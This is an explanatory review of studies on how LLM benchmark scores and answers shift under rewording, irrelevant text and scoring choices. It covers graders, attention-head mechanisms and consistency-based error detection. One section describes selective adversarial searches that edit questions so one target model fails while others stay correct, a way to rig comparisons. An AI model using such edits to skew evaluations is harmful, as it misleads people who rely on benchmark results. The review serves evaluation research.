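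The score was about half for most of the open-weight models and over a quarter for the two commercial models. Romanou and colleagues ran each version once, so the score includes any changes that repeated sampling would have produced. They describe it as an upper bound on the effect of the edits.

The score also measures sensitivity's share of the variance, not its amount. A model that answered every question correctly in 99% of its versions would score 100%, and so would a model that guessed afresh each time. This matters for GPQA and MMLU, where prompt sensitivity accounted for over half of the variance. Romanou and colleagues think models have become similarly competent on these benchmarks, leaving sensitivity as the main difference between them. That is plausible for MMLU, but the smaller models may have been guessing on GPQA's graduate-level science questions.

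A single edit changed the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases, counting even swaps between models with nearly equal scores. The rank correlation, which is 1 when the order stays the same, better reflects the size of the change. It was about 0.9 for splitting words or spacing out punctuation, roughly what two swaps between neighbours would produce. For quotation marks and line breaks it was about 0.65, roughly what moving one model three places would produce.

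### New words and new sentence structures

*Same Meaning, Different Scores* (Kostić, Fallon and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models on questions reworded in two ways. For lexical changes, Llama-3.3-70B replaced words with synonyms. For syntactic changes, a program parsed each sentence and chose a transformation, such as active to passive, which the same Llama model carried out. On MMLU, synonyms lowered accuracy by 7.7 points on average and syntactic changes by 1.6. The gap was smaller on SQuAD, where synonyms lowered the F1 score by 3.4 points on average and syntactic changes by 2.7.

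Kostić and colleagues conclude that models depend more on surface word patterns than on an abstract understanding of grammar. But some of the synonyms may have damaged the questions. One MMLU item asks which approach expresses Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives matter more for survival than others. The correct option is "Hierarchy of needs", the theory's established name. The reworded version changes this to "Ladder of necessities", "Goal-setting" to "Objective-establishing", and "Expectancy-value" to "Anticipation-benefit". A psychology student who knew the theory might also hesitate over these options. Llama made these changes despite being told to preserve specialist terms, so reworded questions need to be checked even when the instructions cover the problem.

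The rankings fit this explanation. MMLU had the largest losses, yet the order of the 23 models hardly changed (Kendall's tau, another rank correlation, was 0.98 for synonyms and 0.99 for syntax). Most models lost between 7 and 10 points, as they would if the rewording had made certain questions harder for every model. The similar losses could also mean that all the models share a weakness. Rankings changed more on SQuAD and on AMEGA, a set of clinical questions, where tau was between 0.87 and 0.93.

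Larger models lost more accuracy on MMLU, with a correlation of 0.84 between the loss and the logarithm of model size. Kostić and colleagues took this to suggest that scale can reduce robustness. However, the smallest models had little accuracy to lose. Llama-3.2-1B scored 25.7% on the original questions, about what guessing would score, and lost 0.9 points. On SQuAD, where even small models mostly do well, larger models tended to lose less.

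### Edits that mislead only one model

An edit that damages a question should lower most models' scores, so researchers have looked for edits that lower only one model's score. Dubrovsky, Gubina and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks*, used search programs that change words or letters in a question until the target model answers wrongly. In an ordinary search, scores fell about equally for the target and the other models, with differences rarely above 5 points. They then added a rule that accepts an edit only if the target gets the question wrong and the reference models still get it right.

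*Selective Perturbations as a Diagnostic for Benchmark-Based LLM Comparisons* tests such a rule on Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, each in turn as the target. The target's accuracy on MMLU questions fell by 38 to 44 points, while the reference models lost at most 4. The rule guarantees that the reference models lose little, so models that took no part in the search are a fairer comparison. Those models lost at most 10 points, which means most of the drop was specific to the target.

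Gemma more often failed after near-synonyms or changes of capitalisation, while Qwen more often failed after cruder substitutions that corrupted a key technical term. Some of these crude edits may have changed the correct answer, as the losses among the uninvolved models suggest. Like any worst-case search, this one can't show how often ordinary rewording would have the same effect, but it does show that someone who chose the wording of a benchmark could make one model look much worse than its rivals.

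### The case that rigid scoring is to blame

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity comes from the way researchers score answers. They start from a result on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, where changing the option labels from letters to numbers completely reversed the ranking of four open models.

A common way to score multiple-choice questions is to compare the probabilities the model gives the options and ignore its written reply. Some of Hua and colleagues' prompt templates ask for a reply such as "I have chosen option [choice]". A model that follows this instruction starts its reply with "I", so the probabilities it gives the option letters at that point may be a poor guide to its choice. Scoring can also misjudge written answers. On NarrativeQA, which asks about stories, the usual word-overlap score gives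 "Fifty years" only half marks when the correct answer is listed as "50 years".

Hua and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-4.1-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama-3.1-8B, with twelve templates on each of six benchmarks. They graded the answers with the usual rigid methods and then with Gemini 2.0 Flash. They gave the grader the question, the correct answer and the model's reply, and asked it whether the reply matched the correct answer.

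Gemma-2-9B's accuracy on ARC-Challenge ranged from 25% to 90% across templates under rigid scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the model grader, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. The paper gives the range under the model grader as 17 points, but twelve scores with a standard deviation of 0.5 can't be more than about 2.5 points apart, so the correct figure is probably 1.7.

The next table shows how closely model rankings under one template matched those under another on average. Each row uses the same models for both methods, seven for MATH and four for the rest. The last column comes from a separate check by people.

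| Benchmark | Rank correlation, rigid scoring | Rank correlation, model as grader | Questions with the same correctness under all 12 templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 | 66% |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68% |

The case is very strong for ARC-Challenge, since the models and templates stayed the same and only the marking changed. MATH also supports it, because its rigid method already recognises equivalent mathematical expressions and using a model grader made no difference. The improvement isn't confined to recent models, as Llama-2-7B's standard deviation also fell from 14 points to 2.

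Other results support this. *Bits or permutations?* cites a comparison of models' first-token probabilities with their written answers, which found that where the two disagreed, the written answer changed less when the options were reordered. In Kostić and colleagues' SQuAD results, substituting synonyms lowered the exact-match score by an average of 4.2 points but a score based on similarity of meaning by only 1.8, although the two scales are not strictly comparable.

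On GPQA, however, the rank correlation was 0.50, so the ranking of the four models still depended a good deal on the template. The twelve multiple-choice templates change only the instructions and the layout, including the option labels. They don't change the question's wording or the order of its options, so the experiment doesn't show whether rigid scoring also explains the effects of synonyms or reordering.

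### Stable averages over changing answers

The human check supports the case only in part. Three students marked one model's answers to 50 questions from each of the six benchmarks, including SimpleQA's factual questions, under all twelve templates. Correctness was the same under every template for 73% of the 300 questions. For the other 80 (27%), the model was right under at least one template and wrong under at least one other.

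Hua and colleagues regard 73% as high and conclude that templates have minimal impact on correctness. But the remaining 27% is a lot for someone who asks a question only once. On GPQA, the correctness of Gemma-2's answers changed on 48% of questions. The scoring objection can't explain these changes, because people marked the answers. Random sampling is also an unlikely explanation, because the models used greedy decoding. Inconsistent marking may explain some changes on NarrativeQA, where the students who marked the answers agreed with one another less often. Using twelve templates is also a demanding test, because one differing result is enough for a question to count as changed.

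Hua and colleagues also report Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that takes account of how often each result changed. With twelve right-or-wrong results per question, Romanou and colleagues' brittleness score equals (1 − kappa) × 11/12. For Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge, kappa was 0.77, so about 22% of the variance came from the template. The share was 30% on GPQA and between 19% and 25% on the other benchmarks.

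Accuracy can stay almost constant despite these changes, because changes on different questions largely cancel. Gemma-2 was right about 90% of the time on ARC-Challenge, so the total variance was about 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and 22% of that is roughly 0.02. If results on different questions change independently, the standard deviation of accuracy across templates is √(0.02/n) for a test of n questions, or about 0.4 percentage points when n is 1,000. Hua and colleagues measured 0.5. Averages as steady as theirs can therefore occur even when individual answers change, so they aren't evidence that those answers are stable.

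### Graders that react to wording

When a model grades answers, the wording of its instructions might change the marks. Bellibatlu and colleagues tested 25 models as graders on 880 items. In one task, the grader decided whether a statement was true, and the instruction began either "Is this statement factually correct?" or "Is the following statement accurate?" To allow for the noise floor, they also repeated each instruction unchanged and measured how much less often a grader agreed with itself across different wordings than across identical repeats.

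Rewording lowered agreement by 5.7 percentage points for factual accuracy, 4.5 for choosing the better of two responses and 3.4 for choosing the more relevant of two passages. Agreement fell by 18.1 points for rating a summary's coherence from 1 to 5, but by 7.4 when the ratings were reduced to high or low, so much of the loss came from the number of possible ratings. After allowing for similarities between models from the same company, only the losses for coherence and factual accuracy were clearly above 2 points, the paper's threshold for a difference that matters in practice. The paper prints all the paired instructions, but no independent judge confirmed that they mean the same thing.

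These graders had to judge what was true or good without being given the correct answer, as Hua and colleagues' grader was. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to Hua and colleagues' setup. Its graders scored answers from 1 to 5 against a reference answer, under five wordings of the instruction. Agreement across wordings, again measured as Fleiss' kappa, ranged from 0.20 for Qwen3-VL to 0.85 for gpt-oss-120b. Agreement was 0.89 when graders received the same instruction repeatedly, and 0.80 when people worked from the reworded instructions, averaged over several tasks. A good grader can therefore be about as consistent as people are, but consistency varies greatly between models.

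Subasic and colleagues also used graders to rank four models on SQuAD. Places in the ranking changed in 43.3% of comparisons between wordings, although this was one of the tasks on which graders agreed most. The four models are strong and probably score almost equally, so a few changed marks can reorder them. On another task, the ranking never changed.

Graders also give inconsistent verdicts when nothing changes. For each of 29 questions, *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) asked GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini 50 times which of two good responses was better. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the grader's majority verdict. Replacing the instruction with an equivalent one changed the majority verdict in five of 20 cases, but this test covered only ten questions and two graders. In *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), which tests graders on whether an AI agent used its software tools correctly,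 changing the prompt moved one grader's results by more than 5 points, while changing the temperature moved them by at most 0.6. The size and direction of the prompt's effect depended on the models involved.

None of this overturns Hua and colleagues' main result. Their grader had to decide whether a reply matched a known answer, which is easier than rating quality. It agreed closely with the students (a kappa of 0.92), and replacing it with GPT-4o-mini hardly changed the ARC-Challenge figures. Hua and colleagues did not test whether rewording the grader's instructions would change its marks.

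### What each side has established

Hua and colleagues have shown that rigid scoring can create very large swings in accuracy and rankings when only the instructions and layout change. An early figure such as 76 points therefore can't count as a measure of how often models choose a different answer unless the scoring is known to recognise a correct answer in any format. Some of Romanou and colleagues' results are open to the same doubt. They asked models to reply with just a letter, and the padding edits that changed rankings most, quotation marks and line breaks, could plausibly alter the form of a reply without changing the choice behind it.

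Individual answers do change, as the researchers who report sensitivity say, and Hua and colleagues' own human marks are some of the best evidence for it. By those marks, the template accounts for between a fifth and a third of the variance on each benchmark, compared with about half for most of Romanou and colleagues' open-weight models. The scoring, the harsher edits and the different models may each explain part of that gap. An experiment could show how much of the gap is real by testing the same models with typing errors, synonyms and new option orders, asking each version of a question several times and having people mark the replies.

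## How irrelevant text reaches the answer inside the model

A language model is a stack of layers. For each token in the prompt, the model keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, and each layer adds to these numbers through attention heads and MLPs. An attention head working at one position takes a weighted average of information from that position and earlier ones, with weights that sum to 1. An MLP works on one position at a time and can add facts associated with a word. After the last layer, the model turns the list at the final position into scores, called logits, for the next token. Only attention heads move information between positions, so irrelevant text can affect the answer only through them.

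Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads, 32 in each of its 32 layers. Finding a head that attends to irrelevant text doesn't show that it affects the answer. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) reviews evidence that attention patterns are a poor guide to what causes an output, and argues for testing heads by changing them. Researchers can switch a head off, block part of its input, or replace its output with its output on another prompt, then check whether the answer changes.

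### Copying from the context

Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found in *Llama See, Llama Do* that a word becomes more likely as the next token simply because it has already appeared in the prompt, an effect they call contextual entrainment. For example, putting "The capital of Canada is Ottawa" before "What color are mangoes on the inside? They are" raises the probability of "Ottawa", and putting the random word "Promotion" there instead raises the probability of "Promotion". The effect appeared in GPT-2 XL and four Llama models, and was stronger for false statements than for true ones.

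These words typically start with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, and the added text multiplies those probabilities by 10 to 100. Even a word that starts at 1 in 1,000 and becomes 100 times more likely reaches only about 1 in 10, so an increase of this size would seldom make the copied word the model's answer.

To find the attention heads responsible, Niu and colleagues gave every head in Llama-3.1-8B an on/off switch and trained the switches to favour the correct answer over the copied word while turning off as few heads as possible. For questions about capital cities, this identified 36 heads. Without added text, the copied word ranked about 1,757th among possible next tokens on average. With the text it rose to 38th, and with the 36 heads off it fell back to 1,290th. The correct capital had an average rank of 1.00 in every condition, so copying caused almost no wrong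 answers on this test, although it was easy to measure.

Niu and colleagues found a different set of 30 to 110 heads for each type of question and concluded that the heads are specific to the type. Zheng and Shi (2026) qualified this conclusion in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, after running the search on 19 types of relation, such as the colour of an object or the tool used for a task. Searching all the types together gave 80 heads, and each single-type set contained about 33 of them on average, compared with about 6 expected by chance. Switching off the 80 heads raised the correct answer's lead over the copied word by 1.46 times as much as the added text had lowered it, so the intervention must also change something other than the effect of the added text.

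In *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, Liu and Chu (2026) also found shared heads, about 2–4% of the total, in base and instruction-tuned versions of three models. Switching them off roughly halved the models' tendency to repeat a sentence from the prompt. Average accuracy rose from 60.7% to 64.5% with the added sentence and fell by 2.3 points without it. Switching off heads chosen for one relation removed nearly all of the repetition but lowered accuracy by 6.8 points.

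The results for one of the models tested, the base version of Gemma-2-9B, show that copying and accuracy can be only loosely connected. It answered 61.5% of questions correctly without added text and 7.8% with a true but irrelevant sentence in front. Switching off the shared heads halved the copying but raised accuracy only to 9.3%. Switching off the same number of random heads barely changed the copying and raised accuracy to 10.4%. Most of the drop in this model's accuracy therefore did not come from the copying that the shared heads control.

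Zhang and colleagues' results with made-up words also suggest that copying isn't the full explanation. These words give a model almost nothing useful or misleading to copy, yet they changed answers in much stronger models, often through calculation errors. Copying may contribute by making unrelated tokens slightly more likely, but it doesn't explain why a model would multiply two numbers incorrectly.

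It is also unclear how copying changes with model size. Liu and Chu found that larger models are generally less prone to repeating a sentence, but an earlier study, summarised by Zhang and colleagues, found that larger models copy meaningless text more. The two studies measured different things in different model families, and neither tested models as large as today's leading ones.

### From "Computers are useful" to a weaker "Berlin"

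Kukreja and colleagues tried to trace every step by which an irrelevant sentence makes a model's answer worse. They studied five open base models: Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-2 XL. In their example about Germany's capital, adding "Computers are useful" to the start of the prompt lowers the logit of "Berlin".

The irrelevant sentence does not seem to damage what the model retrieves about Germany. At the word "Germany", the MLPs add information associated with the country, and they add effectively the same amount with and without the sentence. They also add associations at "Computers".

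Some attention heads then copy words from the irrelevant sentence to the final position. To confirm the copying, Kukreja and colleagues replaced the information at one earlier position with that of a different word, while holding the attention weights fixed. The heads' output moved towards the new word. Some of this copying is ordinary pattern completion, in which a repeated word prompts the model to repeat whatever followed it before. When they removed the repeated word, the heads kept 7–26% of their copying effect. They call this remaining copying parroting.

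Other heads, in the middle layers, attend to words that could be the answer. They gave 19–27% of their attention to a correct answer placed in the context and about 1% to unrelated filler. The middle layers still pass on some of the damage. Replacing the output of all the middle-layer attention heads with their output from the clean prompt restored 41–90% of the logit that "Berlin" and other correct answers had lost. Stopping the same heads from attending to the irrelevant text helped very little, which suggests that the damage was already in their inputs.

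The 41–90% range leaves out Qwen2.5-7B, where a short irrelevant sentence raised the correct answer's logit by 0.5 on average. In the other four models, the correct answer's logit fell by between 0.4 and 1.5. A fall in this logit overstates the harm, because probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, and the logits of competing answers can fall too. In Llama-3.1-8B, the correct answer's logit fell by 1.45, but its lead over the strongest competing answer fell by only 0.28, which cut its odds against that answer by about a quarter. If the competing answer's logit had stayed the same, the odds would have fallen by more than three quarters.

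The next step was to find individual heads linked to the loss. Kukreja and colleagues gave each head an intrusion score:

score = average of [attention to the irrelevant text × fall in the head's direct support for the correct answer]

A head's score on a question is the share of its attention that goes to the irrelevant sentence, multiplied by the fall in its direct support for the correct token. Direct support is how strongly the head's output points towards that token. If the support rises, the fall counts as zero. Suppose a head gives 30% of its attention to the irrelevant sentence, and its support for "Berlin" drops from 0.8 to 0.3. It scores 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 on that question. A head that gives the sentence no attention scores zero, however much its support drops.

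The high-scoring heads are the intrusion heads, and most of them are in the later layers. Restoring the clean output of the top twenty recovered 24% of the lost logit in Llama-3.1-8B, 18% in Mistral-7B, 58% in Pythia-6.9B and 93% in GPT-2 XL. Restoring twenty random heads recovered 2–5%. So the intrusion heads contribute to the loss, but in the two stronger models most of it happens elsewhere.

In Llama-3.1-8B, none of the twenty heads is among the 36 entrainment heads for capital cities. The two groups are therefore different, but the lack of overlap could be due to chance, because two unrelated sets of these sizes would share no heads about half the time.

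To test whether the word "Computers" directly reduces support for "Berlin", Kukreja and colleagues split each intrusion head's output into the part that came from the irrelevant text and the part that came from everything else. The first part made words like "computers" more likely but had almost no direct effect on "Berlin". Support for "Berlin" fell because the second part got weaker.

Attention sums to 1, so any attention the irrelevant sentence gains comes from other tokens. In GPT-2 XL, the irrelevant text gained 25 percentage points of attention, about 9 of which came from the words that state the relation, such as "capital". Much of the lost support came from the question's own words. These results fit a simple account in which the sentence draws attention away from the question. The account fits Llama-3.1-8B less well. In that model, the irrelevant text gained 9 points, nearly all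 from a marker with no content at the start of the prompt. The support was lost mainly through the final position itself, presumably because earlier layers had already altered that position.

To test whether the content of the irrelevant sentence matters, the researchers also compared it with neutral filler of the same length, instead of with no text. The sentence still boosted the words it contained, but support for the correct answer fell much less. Part of the harm therefore seems to come from having any text in front of the question.

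### Restoring the clean state and masking ten heads

Kukreja and colleagues then tested two interventions on four tasks, using every model except GPT-2 XL. GSM-DC and GSM-IC contain arithmetic problems with distracting information. HotpotQA and PubMedQA provide the passages needed to answer a question, along with others that don't help.

The first intervention also runs the model on the clean prompt and, for every token of the answer, copies the residual stream at the final position from the clean run into the distracted one. The second, which uses no clean run, stops about ten intrusion heads from reading the context when they process the final position, and their attention shifts to the rest of the prompt. The researchers chose these heads using simple factual questions and left out heads that retrieve answers from helpful text.

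| Task | Lost accuracy recovered by restoring the clean state | Recovered by masking about ten heads |
|---|---|---|
| GSM-DC | 96.7% | 57.3% |
| GSM-IC | 108.8% | 58.5% |
| HotpotQA | 85.5% | 48.5% |
| PubMedQA | 99.3% | 63.3% |
| *Average* | 97.6% | 56.9% |

The 97.6% figure is weak evidence of where the distraction causes the error. In these models, the replacement happens just before the last two layers, when the answer is nearly settled, so it largely swaps the distracted answer for the clean one. The result confirms that the error passes through the final position, as it must. The replacement is also no use as a repair, because anyone who has the clean prompt can just ask the question without the distraction.

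Masking partly repairs the damage from distraction. On GSM-IC, distraction lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score from 64% to 47%, and the mask raised it to 59%. Mistral-7B fell from 66% to 38% and recovered to 51%. Results varied more than the averages show. On HotpotQA, the mask raised scores by 20 to 34 points with eight extra passages, but changed them by only −4 to +4 points with four. For PubMedQA, the paper's appendix gives 45.3% instead of 63.3%, using only the conditions in which every intervention was tested. With that figure, the overall average would be about 52%.

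The study also doesn't show that the mask works on the four tasks by reversing the process it describes. On the simple factual questions used to find the heads, a short irrelevant sentence lowered the correct answer's logit in Llama-3.1-8B by about 1.45, and masking ten of the heads raised it by only 0.009. The mask may matter more on the four tasks, because small effects may add up over a long answer and the extra passages are much more closely related to the question than a sentence about computers is.

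When all the context was helpful, masking twenty intrusion heads did little harm. It lowered the probability of the correct answer by at most 2.4% of its value in any of the five models, whereas masking the heads that retrieve answers lowered it by 7–17%. The harm matters more when a prompt mixes helpful and irrelevant text. With one sentence of each, masking both made the right answer less likely in Llama, Mistral and Qwen. The mask doesn't distinguish irrelevant text from helpful text, so someone has to mark the irrelevant text first. Masking can also remove an unexpected benefit. On PubMedQA, one extra abstract raised Pythia-6.9B's accuracy from 62% to 66%, and the mask then lowered it to 57%.

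### When the question itself changes

*Fragile Reasoning* looks inside models for the cause of failures that occur without added text. It changes only the names or number formats in arithmetic problems, and counts a flip when a model answers the original correctly and the altered version wrongly.

| Model (instruction-tuned) | Flips, new names | Flips, new number format | Flips, all pairs | Failures fixed by clean states | Failures fixed by the best repair |
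|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 27.3% | 63.1% | 45.1% | 3 of 60 | 5.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 23.5% | 43.8% | 33.5% | 43 of 60 | 12.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.2% | 39.6% | 28.8% | 0 of 60 | 7.2% |

These flip rates are surprisingly high for changes as mild as replacing "$5" with "5 dollars". In Golsefid's tests, even the weakest model always lost less than a fifth of its accuracy when the format changed. One possible reason is that a problem that says "dollars" may lead a model to write "18 dollars" instead of "$18", which a strict scoring program could mark as wrong. Ordinary sampling is an unlikely explanation because decoding was greedy.

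To locate the failures, the researchers replaced the model's internal states on the altered problem with those from the original, one layer at a time, at the positions where the tokens differed. This fixed most of the failures tested in Llama-3-8B and almost none in the other two models. They therefore call Llama's failures localized, Mistral's distributed and Qwen's entangled. With only one model in each category, the differences could reflect these particular models instead of general types of failure.

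In problems that flipped, the model's provisional next-token predictions for the two versions diverged at an earlier layer than in stable problems, and the gap between the versions widened at more of the later layers. The number of later layers where the gap widened was a weak predictor of flips, with an AUROC of at most 0.679. AUROC is the chance that a measure ranks a random flipped problem above a random stable one, so guessing would score 0.5.

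Steering was the most successful repair in each model. It adds the average difference between the original and altered internal states back into the model, and it fixed 27 of 222 failures in Llama-3-8B, 14 of 195 in Qwen2.5-7B and 16 of 305 in Mistral-7B. Retraining a few selected layers did about as well. Directly editing the weights of Qwen's MLPs made results slightly worse and often produced malformed answers.

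The studies differ too much to conclude from these 5–12% repairs, compared with the 57% from masking, that rewording does deeper damage than irrelevant text. Irrelevant text occupies its own part of the prompt, so a mask can cut it off, while a new name is part of the problem and the model has to process it. The models also differ, since Kukreja and colleagues used base versions.

The percentages also have different denominators. *Fragile Reasoning* reports the share of newly wrong answers that a repair corrects, whereas the masking study reports the share of the net loss in accuracy that a repair recovers. Suppose a change makes 30 right answers wrong and 10 wrong answers right, a net loss of 20. A repair that corrects 6 of the 30 fixes 20% of the newly wrong answers but recovers 30% of the net loss. The masking figure can also include questions that the model got wrong even without the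 distraction. A fair comparison would add a sentence to some problems, reword others, and report both measures for the same models.

### Context that shortens reasoning

Most of these experiments examine only the next token or a short answer. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before answering, and irrelevant text can change how much it writes. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) gave five models 400 olympiad-level mathematics problems, both alone and after a long passage of Shakespeare.

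| Model | Accuracy, problem alone | Accuracy after Shakespeare | Reasoning tokens, problem alone | Reasoning tokens after Shakespeare | Reduction in reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8% | 64.0% | 24,180 | 11,876 | 51% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5% | 67.8% | 28,771 | 16,415 | 43% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7% | 67.0% | 9,240 | 6,252 | 32% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8% | 70.8% | 29,615 | 23,380 | 21% |
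| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 82.8% | 80.3% | 23,090 | 19,879 | 14% |

The models that shortened their reasoning most also lost the most accuracy, in the same order. But shorter reasoning isn't always harmful. The study's largest reduction in reasoning length, 74%, came from Gemini 3 Flash on graduate-level science questions that followed another question in the same chat. Its accuracy fell only from 89.6% to 88.7%.

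When irrelevant text shortens the model's reasoning, most of what is lost is checking. On a set of easier mathematics problems, placing Shakespeare before the problem reduced the tokens Qwen3-32B used to reach its first candidate answer by 12%, and the tokens it used after that answer by 36%. Its reasoning showed no sign of confusing the play with the problem, and at most included a brief remark that the text was irrelevant.

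A shorter check might result from different earlier reasoning, so Rodionov and colleagues held the reasoning fixed. They took nearly finished reasoning, removed the last 64 tokens and had the model write 64 new ones. With no irrelevant text in the prompt, the model ended its reasoning 21% of the time, and "Wait" appeared in 11% of continuations. With 16,000 tokens of irrelevant text, those figures were 46% and 5%. The model also assigned higher confidence to the same reasoning when the irrelevant text was present. Only the context differed, so it must have caused these changes. How it does so inside the model is unknown, and nobody has tested whether intrusion heads are involved.

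Accuracy improved somewhat when the researchers added "Wait, let's check everything again" to the end of reasoning that the models had written with a Shakespeare play in the prompt. Gemma 4 31B's accuracy rose from 67.0% to 68.3% with the play still in the prompt and to 71.8% with it removed, close to the original 72.7%. Qwen3.5-27B reached only 69.3% with the play removed, well below its original 74.5%, so much of that model's loss came from the reasoning it had already written. Asking for maximum effort in the prompt left the relative shortening of the reasoning about the same.

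Shorter reasoning is probably not the only reason irrelevant text lowers accuracy. Rodionov and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on examples with irrelevant text, and its reasoning then stayed nearly as long with such text as without it. After this training, 32,000 tokens of earlier chat still lowered its accuracy by 6.3 points, compared with 5.4 before. A long irrelevant passage instead of chat still lowered it by 2.3 points, compared with 3.1 before.

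## Whether a stable answer is a correct one

An answer that stays the same under irrelevant changes to the question is more likely to be right than one that flips, provided that right answers are stable more often than wrong ones. Suppose a model is right on 80% of questions, and 90% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones stay the same across five perturbed versions of each question. The stable answers are 88% right (0.72 / 0.82), while those that flip are only 44% right (0.08 / 0.18). If 80% of the wrong answers are stable instead, the stable answers are 82% right, barely above the original 80%.

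Right answers tend to be more stable, as Dutta and colleagues found in compressed models. But stability only measures how strongly a model favours an answer. On a question with two options, a model that picks the right one 90% of the time will give the same answer on two independent tries in 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of cases, and so will a model that picks the right one 10% of the time. Without other information, we can't distinguish these two models by repeating the question, however many times we do it.

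Agreement between tries is better evidence of correctness when a question has many possible wrong answers. If a model gives the right answer 10% of the time and spreads the rest evenly over nine wrong ones, two tries agree in only 10% of cases. But if the model gives one wrong answer much more often than the others, its tries can agree often and still be wrong.

### Errors that repeat

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call an error self-consistent if the model's greedy answer is wrong and 15 further samples all mean the same thing as that answer. They tested nine models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on science and trivia questions. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more, so self-consistent errors made up a larger share of their mistakes.

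Semantic entropy, a common way to detect errors, groups sampled answers by meaning and measures how widely they spread. Its AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92 when the errors were inconsistent, but between 0.36 and 0.54 when they were self-consistent. This drop follows almost directly from the definition, because no right answer can have lower entropy than an error that never varies. More surprisingly, asking the model whether its own answer was true was also less reliable for self-consistent errors, with AUROC falling from 0.67–0.85 to 0.53–0.75.

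A second model helped detect self-consistent errors, because models rarely share them. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Tan and colleagues trained a detector on the internal states of Llama-3.1-8B, which reached an AUROC of 0.79 on that model's self-consistent errors in science. Adding the internal states of a second model as it read the same answers raised the AUROC to 0.87.

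Steadiness can even be a sign of error. In *I May Not Have Articulated Myself Clearly*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) kept the question unchanged and scored each step of a single answer by adding two quantities: how sharply the model's next-token probabilities had shifted since the previous step, and how uncertain the model was about the next token. On 300 school arithmetic problems, a high peak in this combined score predicted wrong answers, with an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.74. For one of the two models, the shift alone predicted them little better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.52. On ReClor, a test of logical reasoning, the relationship reversed. The study's small models got very few ReClor questions right, and most of their wrong answers were steady. The timing of the peak also mattered in a separate run of 100 arithmetic answers, where accuracy was 46% when the peak came in the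 first quarter of the answer and 14% when it came in the second half, although only 14 answers fell into the second group.

### Changing the question instead of repeating it

Rewording a question can reveal errors that repeated sampling would miss. In *SPUQ*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3, "Will Jay-Z reach the age of 60 before Kendrick Lamar?" Jay-Z is older, so the correct answer is yes, but GPT-3 answered "No" with a probability of 92%. Repeating the question would mostly have produced the same wrong answer. Given four paraphrases, GPT-3 answered "Yes" to two and "No" to two, each with a probability of at least 83%.

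SPUQ turns this disagreement into a confidence score for the original answer:

confidence = Σ w(i) × s(i) / Σ w(i)

Here s(i) is the similarity between the original answer and the answer to version i, and w(i) is the similarity between the two prompts, so mild rewordings count for more than drastic ones. In the Jay-Z example, half the answers match and the confidence is 0.5. Gao and colleagues also varied the temperature, the system message and stray characters such as extra punctuation.

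The SPUQ paper evaluated its confidence scores using expected calibration error (ECE), which groups answers by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps. If a model is 90% confident in a group of answers and 70% of them are right, the gap is 20 percentage points. Across five models, including GPT-4 and PaLM 2, SPUQ cut ECE by about half on average compared with the alternatives. The benefit levelled off at around five perturbed samples.

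Some of that gain may come just from lower confidence. An overconfident model becomes better calibrated when its confidence falls on every question, even if it falls no further on the wrong answers. Raising the temperature, which makes answers vary more in general, also improved calibration in the study. AUROC is a better test of whether a method separates right answers from wrong ones, because lowering every score equally doesn't change it.

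A firmly learned misconception can produce the same wrong answer under every paraphrase. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the usual rationale for perturbing the prompt, which is that it adds information about epistemic uncertainty, meaning uncertainty due to what the model doesn't know. It does so when the model's knowledge is shaky, as in the Jay-Z example, but it can miss a firmly learned misconception, which is also a lack of knowledge.

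### Cross-Contextual Consistency

*Is This Your Final Answer?* tests the inference on a larger scale with a score called Cross-Contextual Consistency, or C3, which compares 30 answers to each original question with 30 given after neutral, on-topic sentences. The researchers calculated C3 on six benchmarks for 16 main models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and models from the Llama 3 and Mistral families.

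When answers fall into clear categories, the score has a simple form. Let p(a) be the share of original answers that equal a, and q(a) the share with added sentences. Apart from a small correction for sampling,

C3 = 1 − ½ × Σ [p(a) − q(a)]²

If the split between two answers moves from 90/10 to 60/40, C3 is 1 − ½ × (0.09 + 0.09) = 0.91. If the model switches completely from one answer to another, C3 is 0.

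The table shows how well three scores separate the questions a model usually gets right from those it usually gets wrong. Each figure is an AUROC averaged over the 16 models.

| Benchmark | Stated confidence | Self-consistency | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (arithmetic) | 0.532 | 0.861 | 0.917 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.542 | 0.643 | 0.722 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 0.528 | 0.812 | 0.847 |
| SimpleQA (short facts) | 0.490 | 0.792 | 0.823 |
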